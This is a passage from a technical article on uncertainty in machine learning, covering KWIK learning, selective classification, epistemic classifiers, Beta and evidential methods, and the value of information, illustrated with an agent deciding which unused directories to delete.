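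In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With 10 customers there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner answers "I don't know" at most 89 times. If it memorized the outcome for each group instead, it might have to see all 1,024 groups.

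The learner can often answer before it has identified the true rule. In another example, the learner has to predict the distance between an unknown point on a plane and any location it is given. After it has learned the distances from two locations, two candidate points usually remain. Both candidates are equally far from any location on the line through those two locations, so the learner already knows the answer there.

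The limit of |H| − 1 allows for the worst possible order of inputs. If 1,000 directories all have different ages, a cutoff can label them in 1,001 different ways. Suppose every directory is in use and the agent sees them in order from the most recently opened to the oldest. Each one could be the first unused directory, so the agent answers "I don't know" all 1,000 times. If the agent could choose which directories to ask about, it could start with the middle one and halve the remaining range with each question, which would determine the labels of all 1,000 in 10 questions.

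### "I don't know" as a reason to act

Li and colleagues designed KWIK mainly for agents that learn by exploring. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network, taking one of three paths each time. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three features, and the agent doesn't know the weights. On its first trip it takes the middle path, whose total cost is 13. An agent that fits plausible weights to what it has seen might estimate the cost of each of the other two paths at 14, and it would then take the middle path forever.

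A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. A link with features [1, 1, 1] cost 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] cost 1, so a link with [0, 1, 1] must cost 2. The bottom path therefore costs exactly 14. The top path includes links with features [0, 0, 1], and the observations so far don't determine their cost. The agent therefore tries the top path and finds that it costs only 12.

Here the agent treats "I don't know" as a reason to try something. That makes sense when a trial can do little harm and the agent can repeat it. An agent could find out whether a directory is in use by deleting it, but it would learn the answer too late to prevent the harm. The set of open possibilities doesn't determine whether the agent should try an action or hold back, so the rule for acting must also account for the stakes.

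### The price of certainty

An agent that acts only when certain can need far more questions than the mistakes it avoids would justify. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the example of a rule that is positive for exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs. If exactly one of 1,024 directories is in use, an agent that always guesses "unused" makes one mistake, while an agent that has to be certain may ask about 1,023 directories before it finds the one in use.

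With the directory payoffs, deleting all 1,024 earns 1,023 − 19, or 1,004. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.2, an agent that asks first earns about 818 in the worst case, where it needs all 1,023 questions. Guessing is better than that, even though it guarantees a mistake. If a wrong deletion had a payoff of −999, guessing would earn only 24, and asking would be much better.

In another example from Li and colleagues, an output is positive only if certain conditions from a list of n all hold. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times.

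*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case where the loss from a mistake is infinite and the loss from abstaining is finite. If the loss from a mistake is finite, the payoff threshold is below 1, so no finite loss justifies requiring certainty before acting.

There are also intermediate versions. According to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), earlier researchers found an algorithm that makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most

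$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

times. For 1,000 hypotheses, allowing one mistake reduces the limit from 999 abstentions to about 63, and allowing two reduces it to 30. An operator who can tolerate a single wrong deletion therefore saves the owner most of the interruptions.

### Perfect selective classification

Unlike KWIK learners, which keep getting feedback, the learner in El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) receives m random labeled examples at the start and no feedback afterwards. They asked how much it can cover if its selective risk must be zero. Their learner accepts an input only if every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label.

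No other strategy that also guarantees zero errors has higher coverage. To have higher coverage, a strategy would have to label some input on which two hypotheses in the version space disagree. Its label would contradict one of them, and that hypothesis may be the true rule, since it fits all the examples. The strategy therefore couldn't guarantee zero errors.

For a finite class F, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

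$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner covers at least 92.8% of cases without error. If it instead picked any hypothesis in the version space and answered every time, a standard result puts its error rate at no more than

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\ln|F|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

or about 0.76%. A missed deletion loses 1 and a wrong one loses 19, so the guaranteed limit on the average loss is about 0.07 per directory for the selective learner and 0.14 for the one that always answers. If both kinds of error lost 1, the learner that always answers would have the better guarantee.

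The first bound gets worse much faster than the second as the class grows, because it contains |F| where the second contains log |F|. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that this is unavoidable for some classes. With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no coverage. In their example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. For any new point on an arc, some line fits all the examples but puts the new point on the wrong side. The learner therefore abstains on essentially every new case, however many examples it has seen, although an ordinary linear classifier would soon get nearly all of them right.

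The learner may do better on real data. If the inputs come from a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters, the share of cases it rejects shrinks roughly like $(\log m)^{d^2}/m$, where m is the sample size and d is the number of features. The exponent is 4 with two features but 100 with ten. At 100, the guarantee is useless for any realistic sample size, though actual coverage may be much better.

The learner can check whether its hypotheses agree on a new input without listing them. It adds the input to the training data with a positive label and checks whether any hypothesis fits all the data, then does the same with a negative label. If both labels fit, it abstains. For linear classifiers, this takes two fast computations. The test is little use for a large neural network, which can usually fit one more example whatever its label, so the learner would abstain on almost every input.

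El-Yaniv and Wiener later connected this kind of abstention to choosing which labels to ask for, in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (2012). They showed how to turn results about coverage into results about the number of questions a learner needs. Some problems need exponentially fewer questions, as when 10 questions settle 1,000 directories.

### Wrong labels, chance and missing hypotheses

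All these guarantees assume that the labels are correct and that the true rule is in the class. If either assumption fails, the learner can be certain of a wrong answer.

Suppose the true cutoff is 120 days and somebody mistakenly labels a directory last opened 100 days ago "unused". If some cutoff still fits all the labels, the agent discards the true one and never reconsiders it. It may then delete a directory that was opened 110 days ago and is still in use. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that 200 labels are all correct is only about 13%. Sometimes the wrong labels contradict each other, so no cutoff fits and the agent can detect an error, but it can't detect a wrong label that only shifts the gap.

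In the case of directory A, which involves chance, 30 of 1,000 comparable directories were in use. If the agent can't tell those 30 from the rest, no rule that gives identical directories the same label fits the data, so the version space is empty. This model therefore has no way to represent the agent's large and useful record.

KWIK can handle chance by predicting a probability instead of a label. To learn the probability of an event to within ε, with a failure rate of at most δ, a learner answers "I don't know" at most

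$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

times. For the agent to be sure that directories like A are above the 0.95 threshold when the estimate is 0.97, ε has to be 0.02, which takes about 4,600 cases at δ = 0.05. The exact bound from the previous section reached that conclusion with 1,000, because this formula has to hold for every probability and is loose for those near 0 or 1. Either way, the agent ends up knowing how likely the directory is to be unused, and it still has to decide whether that is enough.

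Li and colleagues also combine learners that predict probabilities. If two predictions differ by at most ε, the combined learner returns their midpoint. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", observes the outcome, and adds to a running total of each learner's squared errors until it can discard one. The two estimates for directory C, 0.999 and 0.941, differ by 0.058, so with ε = 0.02 the learner answers "I don't know". By their inequality, about 9,700 cases with the same gap are enough to tell which estimator is worse at δ = 0.05. In practice far fewer should be enough, because a run of 60 unused directories would have a probability of only 2.6% if the 0.941 estimate were right.

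A missing hypothesis is harder to deal with, because the labels may never reveal it. Suppose a company has to keep a tax archive that nobody has opened for three years. Every cutoff in the version space labels it "unused", so the agent deletes it. A KWIK learner gets feedback only after it says "I don't know", so it never learns of the mistake and will delete the next archive as well. Li and colleagues listed the case where the true rule lies outside the class as an open problem.

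Later work replaced the guarantee of no errors with a weaker one. Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Selective Classification* drops the assumption that some hypothesis is perfect. Their learner matches the predictions of the best hypothesis in the class on the cases it accepts, and the region it rejects shrinks as data accumulate. The exact method is hard to compute, but in their experiments an approximation did consistently better than the usual practice of rejecting inputs near the decision boundary. *Online Learning with Abstention* also drops the assumption and bounds *regret*, which is how much worse the learner does than the best available alternative in hindsight.

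Neither guarantee prevents the agent from deleting the tax archive. Even the best cutoff classifies the archive as "unused", so a learner that matches that cutoff may delete it. The agent needs a richer class of hypotheses, such as one that takes the type of document into account, but a richer class leaves more cases on which the hypotheses disagree.

### Epistemic classifiers

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, apply a similar test to neural networks. They compare the network's prediction with the labels of nearby training examples instead of searching through everything the network could have learned. Their *epistemic classifier* is based on the philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The network's prediction is the belief, and the nearby examples provide the justification. They dropped the requirement of truth,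 so the classifier can be wrong when it reports "I know", or right only by luck, as in a Gettier case.

The classifier works in four steps:

1. Run the network on input x and record its prediction g(x).
2. In each of a few chosen layers of the network, find the training examples whose internal activations are close to those of x.
3. Collect the labels of these neighbors from all the chosen layers in a set J(x). If any layer has no neighbors, J(x) is empty.
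4. Compare g(x) with J(x).

If J(x) contains only the predicted label, the output is "I know". If it contains the predicted label and at least one other, the output is "I may know". If it doesn't contain the predicted label, either because there are no neighbors or because they all have other labels, the output is "I don't know".

There are two main ways to choose neighbors. The *epsilon-ball* version takes every training example within a fixed distance, so an unusual input may have none. The *nearest-neighbor* version takes the k closest examples, however far away, so it always finds some. If the ball is very small, the classifier answers "I don't know" to everything, and if it is very large, the classifier always answers "I may know" because every input has neighbors of every class. Virani and colleagues chose the ball size that gives the most "I know" answers on validation data.

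They compared these versions with a softmax threshold, which accepts a prediction if the network's highest class probability is above a cutoff. The epistemic classifier accepts a prediction if it outputs "I know". Two of the datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and a set of German traffic signs. The adversarial inputs are images with small changes calculated to make the network misclassify them.

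| Dataset and method | Ordinary images accepted | Accuracy on those | Adversarial images accepted | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, softmax threshold | 62.2% | 99.8% | 85.1% | 2.6% |
| Digits, nearest neighbors | 67.1% | 99.9% | 22.2% | 2.8% |
| Digits, epsilon-ball | 59.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Signs, softmax threshold | 46.6% | 100.0% | 63.1% | 6.4% |
| Signs, nearest neighbors | 59.5% | 100.0% | 41.4% | 9.9% |
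| Signs, epsilon-ball | 48.8% | 99.9% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The methods are about equally accurate on ordinary images. The softmax threshold accepted more adversarial images than ordinary ones, so the attack made the network more confident as well as wrong. The epsilon-ball version rejected essentially all the adversarial digits. On traffic signs, it accepted 140 of every 1,000 adversarial images and was wrong about roughly 138 of them. The softmax threshold did far worse, accepting 631 and getting roughly 590 wrong, but the epsilon-ball version would still be a poor basis for an irreversible action. The attack works by raising the network's error, and an attacker who also tried to fool the neighbor check might succeed more often.

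The results on other data were mixed. On a set of time series, the epsilon-ball version accepted more adversarial inputs than the softmax threshold did (34.3% against 24.3%) and was much more accurate on them (94.2% against 56.2%). On power-grid stability data with moderate random noise added, it accepted 33.1% of inputs and was right about only 73.8% of them.

Virani and colleagues think the most important weakness is the measure of distance. Two inputs can be close together in the early layers of a network and still mean different things. On a file server, for example, an abandoned backup and the only copy of a client's records might have similar names, sizes and dates. Virani and colleagues also list the computation needed to search for neighbors in large networks, the storage the method needs, and sparse data.

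An epistemic classifier separates directory D from the other directories. If D has no neighbors within the chosen distance, the epsilon-ball version returns "I don't know", even though the network outputs 0.97. The nearest-neighbor version would find some distant log folders and might return "I know".

The classifier does worse with directory A. Because 30 of the 1,000 comparable directories were in use, the set contains both labels and the classifier answers "I may know", as it would if 500 had been in use. More data can also make the agent less willing to act. If 3% of directories of some type are in use, the chance that all the neighbors are unused is about 74% with 10 neighbors and about 5% with 100. The evidence for deleting gets stronger while the classifier moves from "I know" to "I may know". Counting the labels instead of listing them would fix this, but the result would be an estimated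 probability, which again needs a threshold.

Virani and colleagues planned further work on adversarial attacks and on methods that don't depend on neural networks. More recently, *KnowRL* (2025) used agreement to train language models to judge their own abilities more consistently. Starting from a few verified examples, a model proposes tasks that it believes it can or cannot do, and is rewarded when its own judgments about them agree. An epistemic classifier compares a prediction with labeled data, but this method compares the model's judgments with each other, so a model that consistently overrates itself can still produce judgments that agree.

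### When an agent's own predictors disagree

Tanwisuth (2025), in *Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities*, an unpublished draft, proposes an acting rule based entirely on agreement inside the agent. The agent contains K predictors, and predictor k gives each action a a score $Q_k(a)$ between 0 and 1. For a set of weights W on the predictors, the agent chooses actions at random with probabilities

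$$\pi_W(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{K}W_kQ_k(a)\right).$$

These probabilities are the agent's *policy*. The temperature τ controls how strongly it favors the action with the highest score. The agent also uses an *abstraction*, a function that treats some combinations of scores as equivalent.

In the draft, the agent may act only if two conditions hold. *Sufficiency* requires the abstraction to keep every distinction that matters to the decision, so any two combinations of scores that it treats as equivalent must lead to nearly the same policy. *Stability* requires any two admissible sets of weights to lead to nearly the same policy. The draft measures the difference between policies by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If the largest divergence under either condition reaches a limit ε, the agent abstains.

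In the draft, Tanwisuth illustrates both failures with three predictors and three actions, using τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. In the first combination, every predictor gives the actions scores of 1, 0 and 0. In the second, one predictor raises its score for the second action to 0.1. Tanwisuth calculates a divergence of 0.019 for sufficiency and 0.041 for stability, and concludes that each requires the agent to abstain.

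The arithmetic is wrong. Dividing scores of 1, 0 and 0 by 0.2 gives 5, 0 and 0, which makes the probability of the first action about 0.987, not the draft's 0.88. With the correct probabilities, the divergences are about 0.0001 and 0.001, both well below 0.01, so the agent may act. For the stability test to fail, the dissenting predictor would have to give the second action a score of about 0.23.

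The sufficiency test doesn't apply to the example, because the two combinations have different average scores and the draft's abstraction only treats combinations with the same average as equivalent. If the policy depends only on the average, an averaging abstraction can never fail this test, because combinations with the same average have the same policy.

More seriously, the stability test depends on which weights are admissible, and the draft's Algorithm 2 chooses them. The algorithm starts with equal weights, generates candidates from information such as each predictor's past accuracy, and adds them only if the divergence stays below ε. Because the algorithm has already excluded every set of weights that would fail the test, the agent always passes. To make the test meaningful, somebody would have to fix the admissible weights without looking at the policies they produce.

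Even with fixed weights, the outcome depends on the temperature. For directory C, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score for deletion equals the probability that the directory is unused, and the score for leaving it alone is 0.95. One estimator scores deletion at 0.999 and the other at 0.941, so they recommend opposite actions. If the agent may put all the weight on either estimator, the divergence at τ = 0.2 is about 0.0104, and the agent just fails the test. At τ = 0.3 it is about 0.005, and the agent passes. A higher temperature moves both policies closer to choosing each action with equal probability, so the divergence shrinks even though the estimators still disagree.

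Tanwisuth claims that the two conditions are necessary and jointly sufficient for an action to be justified, but they don't seem necessary. If one predictor strongly favors compressing a directory and another strongly favors moving it to cheaper storage, the agent fails the stability test and abstains, even if both steps are reversible and either would be fine.

Passing the stability and sufficiency tests is also not enough to justify acting, because predictors can share an error. Suppose an agent has three predictors, all trained on log folders, and each gives directory D a 0.97 probability of being unused. Every set of weights on the predictors leads to the same policy, so the agent passes the stability test at any temperature. With an averaging abstraction, it passes the sufficiency test too. But none of the predictors was trained on a directory like D, so their agreement is evidence only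 that they learned from the same data.

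## Probability distributions over probabilities

A second-order distribution gives a weight to every possible value of θ, the true probability that a directory of this kind is unused. Unlike a list of open possibilities or a single probability, it can record that 970 unused directories out of 1,000 is a stronger basis for an estimate than 29 out of 30.

### The Beta distribution

For a yes-or-no question, the usual second-order distribution is the *Beta distribution*, with density

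$$f(\theta)=\frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is a constant that makes the total weight 1. The mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean the distribution gets narrower as α + β grows. The agent starts with some values of α and β, its *prior*. It adds 1 to α for each comparable directory that was unused and 1 to β for each that was in use. The result is its *posterior*, and it is exactly what Bayes' theorem prescribes.

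An agent without earlier evidence often starts with one of two priors. The *uniform prior* (α = β = 1) treats every value of θ as equally likely. The *Jeffreys prior* (α = β = 1/2), named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight near 0 and 1. With the usual payoffs of +1, −19 and 0, they lead to these decisions:

| Directory and prior | Posterior | Mean | Expected payoff of deleting | Decision |
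|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, uniform | Beta(971, 31) | 0.969 | 0.38 | Delete |
| A, Jeffreys | Beta(970.5, 30.5) | 0.970 | 0.39 | Delete |
| B, uniform | Beta(30, 2) | 0.9375 | −0.25 | Leave alone |
| B, Jeffreys | Beta(29.5, 1.5) | 0.952 | 0.03 | Delete |

The prior hardly matters for A, but it determines the outcome for B. An agent that starts with the uniform prior and no data gives a 5% probability to θ being above 0.95, and it must see 19 unused directories in a row before it will delete one. With the Jeffreys prior, the probability is 14% and the agent must see 10. Thirty cases are too few to settle which prior is better. An agent with records for many other kinds of directory could fit a prior to those, which would be easier to defend than either default.

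### Why a wide spread does not forbid acting

For a known θ, the expected payoff of deleting is 20θ − 19. This is linear in θ, so its average over the second-order distribution is 20 times the mean of θ, minus 19. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) derives the general rule that an agent maximizing expected payoff first averages its second-order distribution into one predictive probability, then acts on that probability.

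Suppose the agent has the uniform prior and has seen 23 directories of one kind, all unused, and 998 of another kind, 959 of them unused. The posteriors are Beta(24, 1) and Beta(960, 40). Both have a mean of 0.96, so deleting has an expected payoff of 0.20 in both cases. For the first kind, there is a 29% chance that θ is below 0.95, where deleting loses on average. The agent should still delete, because the expected gain from values above 0.95 outweighs the expected loss from values below it.

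The same goes for directory D. If the agent expresses its doubts about D by widening the distribution around 0.97 without changing the mean, it will still delete D. Its doubts change the decision only if they lower the mean. Anyone who thinks the spread itself should count against acting needs a different rule, such as the worst-case rules used with credal sets.

A second-order distribution keeps the agent from treating the frequency in a short record as the true probability. The observed frequency for the first kind is 23 out of 23, and an agent that used this as its probability would expect a payoff of 1.00 from each deletion instead of 0.20. Simeone warns that replacing the posterior with a single best-fitting estimate can lead to this kind of disappointment.

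The spread also affects how risky a batch of deletions is. If the agent deletes 100 directories of one kind, the expected total loss is 20 for either kind. But uncertainty about θ alone gives that total a standard deviation of about 77 for the kind with 23 cases and 12 for the kind with 998, because an error about θ affects all 100 deletions at once. This difference would matter to an operator who could not absorb a large loss.

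### What more evidence is worth

The *value of information* is the expected payoff of deciding after receiving the information, minus the expected payoff of deciding now. In C, the two estimators give 0.999 and 0.941. If "equally credible" means that each has a 50% chance of being right, the mean is 0.97 and deleting now has an expected payoff of 0.40. Suppose the agent can first find out which estimator is right. If the 0.999 estimator is right, the agent deletes the directory, for an expected payoff of 0.98. If the 0.941 estimator is right, deleting would lose 0.18 on average, so the agent leaves the directory alone and gets 0. The average of the two payoffs is 0.49, which is 0.09 more than the expected payoff of deleting now. The agent should therefore find out first if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 0.09.

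A and B have the uniform prior, and the corresponding step for them is to collect comparable cases until θ is known exactly. The last column of the table instead gives the value of a correct answer from the owner about this particular directory.

| Directory | Expected payoff now | Gain from learning θ | Gain from learning whether this directory is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.00005 | 0.59 |
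| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

More data of the same kind has almost no value for A, because θ is very unlikely to turn out below 0.95. The spread affects whether it is worthwhile to examine more cases or compare the estimators, so the agent can't decide that from a single probability. The spread doesn't affect whether to ask the owner about this one directory, because the last column depends only on the mean.

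A small amount of data can be worth nothing even when a lot would be valuable. For B with the uniform prior, eight more unused directories would raise the mean only to 38/40, or 0.95, where deleting and leaving alone are equally good, so checking eight or fewer can't improve the next decision. Checking nine can, because there is a 60% chance that all nine are unused, which would raise the mean to 39/41. The expected gain is about 0.015 if one directory of that kind is waiting, and about 1.5 if 100 are. With the Jeffreys prior, checking just one more directory is worth 0.027, because finding it in use would stop the agent from deleting B.

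### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Researchers often want to know how much of a model's uncertainty is epistemic without first specifying a decision. The most common method uses *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. If $\bar\theta$ is the mean of the second-order distribution, then

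$$\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)-\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the *mutual information* between θ and the outcome. It measures how much the predictions differ across candidate values of θ.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts from an X-ray a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. This one bit of uncertainty is entirely aleatoric if the scan is truly ambiguous, and entirely epistemic if the scan clearly shows one diagnosis or the other but the model can't tell which. In C, the total uncertainty is H(0.97), or 0.194 bits. The aleatoric part is the average of H(0.999) and H(0.941), or 0.167 bits, which leaves 0.027 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

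That figure does not show whether resolving the disagreement is worthwhile. If the second estimator had given 0.951 instead of 0.941, the epistemic part would be nearly as large, at 0.022 bits. But both estimates would then be above 0.95, so the agent would go ahead with the deletion whichever estimate was right, and resolving the disagreement would have no value.

Bickford Smith and colleagues base their criticism in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* on this kind of mismatch. They define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it takes the action that is best by its own beliefs. This definition yields the variance when the task is to guess a number under squared error, and entropy when the task is to state a probability under log loss. Entropy is therefore the right measure for some decisions, but an agent with a different loss should use a different measure.

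In the directory example, the loss can be the shortfall from the best payoff possible in hindsight. Deleting a directory that is in use loses 19, and sparing an unused one loses 1. For C, the expected loss is then 0.57. It would be 0.48 on average if the agent learned which estimator was right, so 0.09 of the uncertainty is reducible, which equals the value of information. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that their measure generalizes this older idea from statistics. They add that the reducible part depends on what data the agent can collect. For example, an agent that can ask an infallible owner about the directory can remove all 0.57.

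Bickford Smith and colleagues' second criticism applies even where entropy is the right measure. Mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, though people often treat it as the actual amount. The estimate depends on current predictions of future data, which may be poor when the model has seen few cases. In simple simulations with exact Bayesian updating, they found large errors for small samples, which shrank as the data grew. In some earlier studies, assuming that all of the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than using mutual information. Mutual information is still good for choosing which examples to label next, and better than total entropy. They suggest this is because it tracks how much the next observation will change the model's parameters, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time.

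Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated at all. They cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be an epistemic task. An agent that used one estimate to decide whether to gather evidence and the other to decide whether to give up would, in effect, base both decisions on the same number.

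Researchers also define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently. When a model is too simple for its data, some count the remaining error as aleatoric because more data won't remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a richer model would. The agent's mistake about the tax archive is this kind of error.

For agents that work with people, the distinction still helps in deciding whether to ask the user or look up a fact. But according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), agents also face uncertainty that fits neither label neatly, such as uncertainty that one agent passes on to another.

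None of these splits measures whether the model's beliefs are accurate, so Bickford Smith and colleagues keep evaluation against external truth separate from uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) instead combines the two in one sum, where a bias term compares the model's beliefs with external truth and further terms measure the model's uncertainty.

### How a model arrives at a distribution

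Counting works when the agent has a list of comparable cases. A neural network usually receives each input only once, so it needs another way to get a second-order distribution.

*Bayesian methods* put a prior on the network's parameters and update it on the training data. Each setting of the parameters gives a probability for the directory, so the posterior over settings gives a distribution over those probabilities. Calculating the posterior exactly is rarely feasible for a large network. Simeone lists the usual ways to approximate it: the Laplace method, which fits a bell curve around the best parameters; variational inference, which finds the closest match in a simpler family of distributions; and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples.

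A simpler method is an *ensemble*, in which engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and treat the spread of their outputs as the second-order distribution. C's two estimators form an ensemble.

Both approaches depend on the model class. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian model) on a large sample from a curve that varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. Neither could fit the rapidly varying part. With enough data, both converged on wrong probabilities there and gave low uncertainty estimates, because every version of each model made the same mistake.

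*Evidential deep learning* trains a network to output the second-order distribution directly. For a yes-or-no question, the network outputs the Beta distribution's parameters, α and β, instead of one probability. For more than two labels, it outputs the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to several outcomes. Users often interpret the sum of the parameters as the amount of evidence behind the prediction. The method appeals to engineers because it needs only one network and one pass per prediction.

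According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022), a well-known evidential classifier by Sensoy and colleagues is based on *subjective logic*, a system that reasons with opinions instead of single probabilities. An opinion divides a total weight of 1 into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r cases for a claim, s cases against it and the uniform prior,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

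Adding half of u to b gives back the mean of the Beta distribution. For A, belief that the directory is unused is 0.968, disbelief is 0.030 and uncertainty is 0.002. For B, they are 0.906, 0.031 and 0.0625. If the agent decides that none of its past cases are comparable to a directory like D, u is 1 and the mean is 0.5, so the agent would not delete it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) calls uncertainty from a lack of evidence *vacuity* and classifies it as epistemic because more evidence reduces it.

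A Beta distribution can't represent every kind of doubt, however. In C, two sources contradict each other. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as their two estimates is roughly Beta(33, 1), the posterior after finding 32 out of 32 directories unused. As an opinion, that is a belief of 0.94, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.06. It describes a short record with no exceptions and leaves out the contradiction between the sources.

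### Why training does not reward honest uncertainty

An evidential network has to learn its second-order distribution from ordinary labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) explain why this is difficult in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. A network can learn probabilities from labels because labels are samples from the true probabilities. To learn a distribution over θ in the same way, it would need samples of θ, which can't exist because each input has only one true θ. The second-order distribution describes the learner's state of knowledge, and no label shows what that should be.

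Developers have tried two ways of applying an ordinary loss. In one, the network pays the average loss over all values of θ in its distribution. For squared error, with y = 1 for an unused directory and 0 for one in use, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta)^2\big]=(y-\bar\theta)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The spread of the distribution adds to the loss whatever the label is, so the network does best by removing the spread. Bengs and colleagues show that the same happens with any convex loss. If the training data consist of 30 otherwise identical directories, 29 of them unused, the loss is lowest when the distribution is a spike at 29/30. The same would be true of 29,000 out of 30,000.

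The other approach averages the network's distribution into a single probability before computing the loss. The loss depends only on the mean, so Beta(29, 1) and Beta(2,900, 100) have the same loss and training doesn't favor either.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended these results to predictions of quantities and counts, and tested them in simulation. For comparison, they defined a *reference distribution*, the spread of predictions that an ordinary network would give for an input if it were retrained on many fresh samples of the same size. They estimated it by drawing 100 new training sets. Networks trained with the averaged loss reported almost no uncertainty, and their values of α and β were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with the loss on the mean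 gave very different distributions when retrained on identical data.

In practice, developers add a penalty that pulls each distribution toward a broad one, with a weight λ that they choose. Bengs and colleagues note that the idea has a sound basis, because adding the right penalty once to the log loss reproduces Bayes' theorem. But the evidential methods that Jürgens and colleagues analyse apply the penalty at every training example, and this changes the result. Suppose that all the examples are identical, a fraction f of them are unused, and the penalty pulls toward the uniform distribution. With the averaged log loss, the best distribution is then

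$$\text{Beta}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{\lambda},\;1+\frac{1-f}{\lambda}\right).$$

The network always outputs evidence equivalent to 1/λ cases, whether it was trained on 30 examples or a million. The choice of λ can therefore change a decision. For directory A, where f = 0.97, the mean is 0.961 if λ is 0.01, and the agent deletes the directory, but if λ is 0.05, the mean falls to 0.927 and the agent leaves it alone.

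Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data, and prove that some choices of λ always give a distribution that differs from the reference for some input. In their simulation, no value they tried from 0.001 to 0.5 brought the distributions close to the reference. They acknowledge that the reference is only one reasonable choice, since it depends on the type of network and its training. But an agent that reports the same amount of evidence after 30 cases as after a million is wrong on almost any account of what the second-order distribution should mean.

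Evidential networks can still be useful for ranking inputs. An agent that wants to flag unfamiliar directories only needs D to get a higher uncertainty score than A, and these networks often do well on such tasks. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue that the networks are best understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which succeed in practice despite measuring uncertainty poorly. But a ranking is not enough to calculate the value of information, because an agent has to compare that value with the cost of asking.

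### Several labels for the same input

Bengs and colleagues assume that each input has one label. Two groups have shown that the problem can be solved when inputs have more than one. In the X-ray example, suppose two doctors independently judge each scan to which the model gives 50%. If the scans are ambiguous, the doctors will disagree on about half of them. If each scan is clear and only the model is uncertain, they will always agree. With one label per scan, both situations produce the same even mix of labels.

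The 900 log folders and 100 database folders work the same way. Suppose the agent that gives all of them a probability of 0.97 receives folders in pairs. The two folders in a pair are alike in every respect the agent could observe, and therefore have the same θ (0.99 for log folders, 0.79 for database folders). When the first folder is in use, the second is in use 15% of the time rather than 3%, because the first was probably a database folder. If the agent had already used everything relevant about the pair, learning whether the first folder was in use would not have helped it predict the second.

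Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. They train a model on two independent answers to each question and let it "cheat" by looking at the first while it predicts the second. The more the first answer improves the prediction, the less information the model had about the question. Among the folders to which the agent gave 0.97, both folders of a pair are unused with probability 0.9445. If the two were unrelated, that probability would be 0.97², or 0.9409. The difference, 0.0036, is the variance of θ among these folders. They call a model *second-order calibrated* if it reports both the correct average and the correct variance of θ for the inputs that it fails to distinguish, and they prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers.

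The experiments tested the method on photographs that had each been labeled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label. The harder version added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each image. A model with well-calibrated uncertainty should predict a variance equal to its actual squared error.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual error | Predicted variance, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
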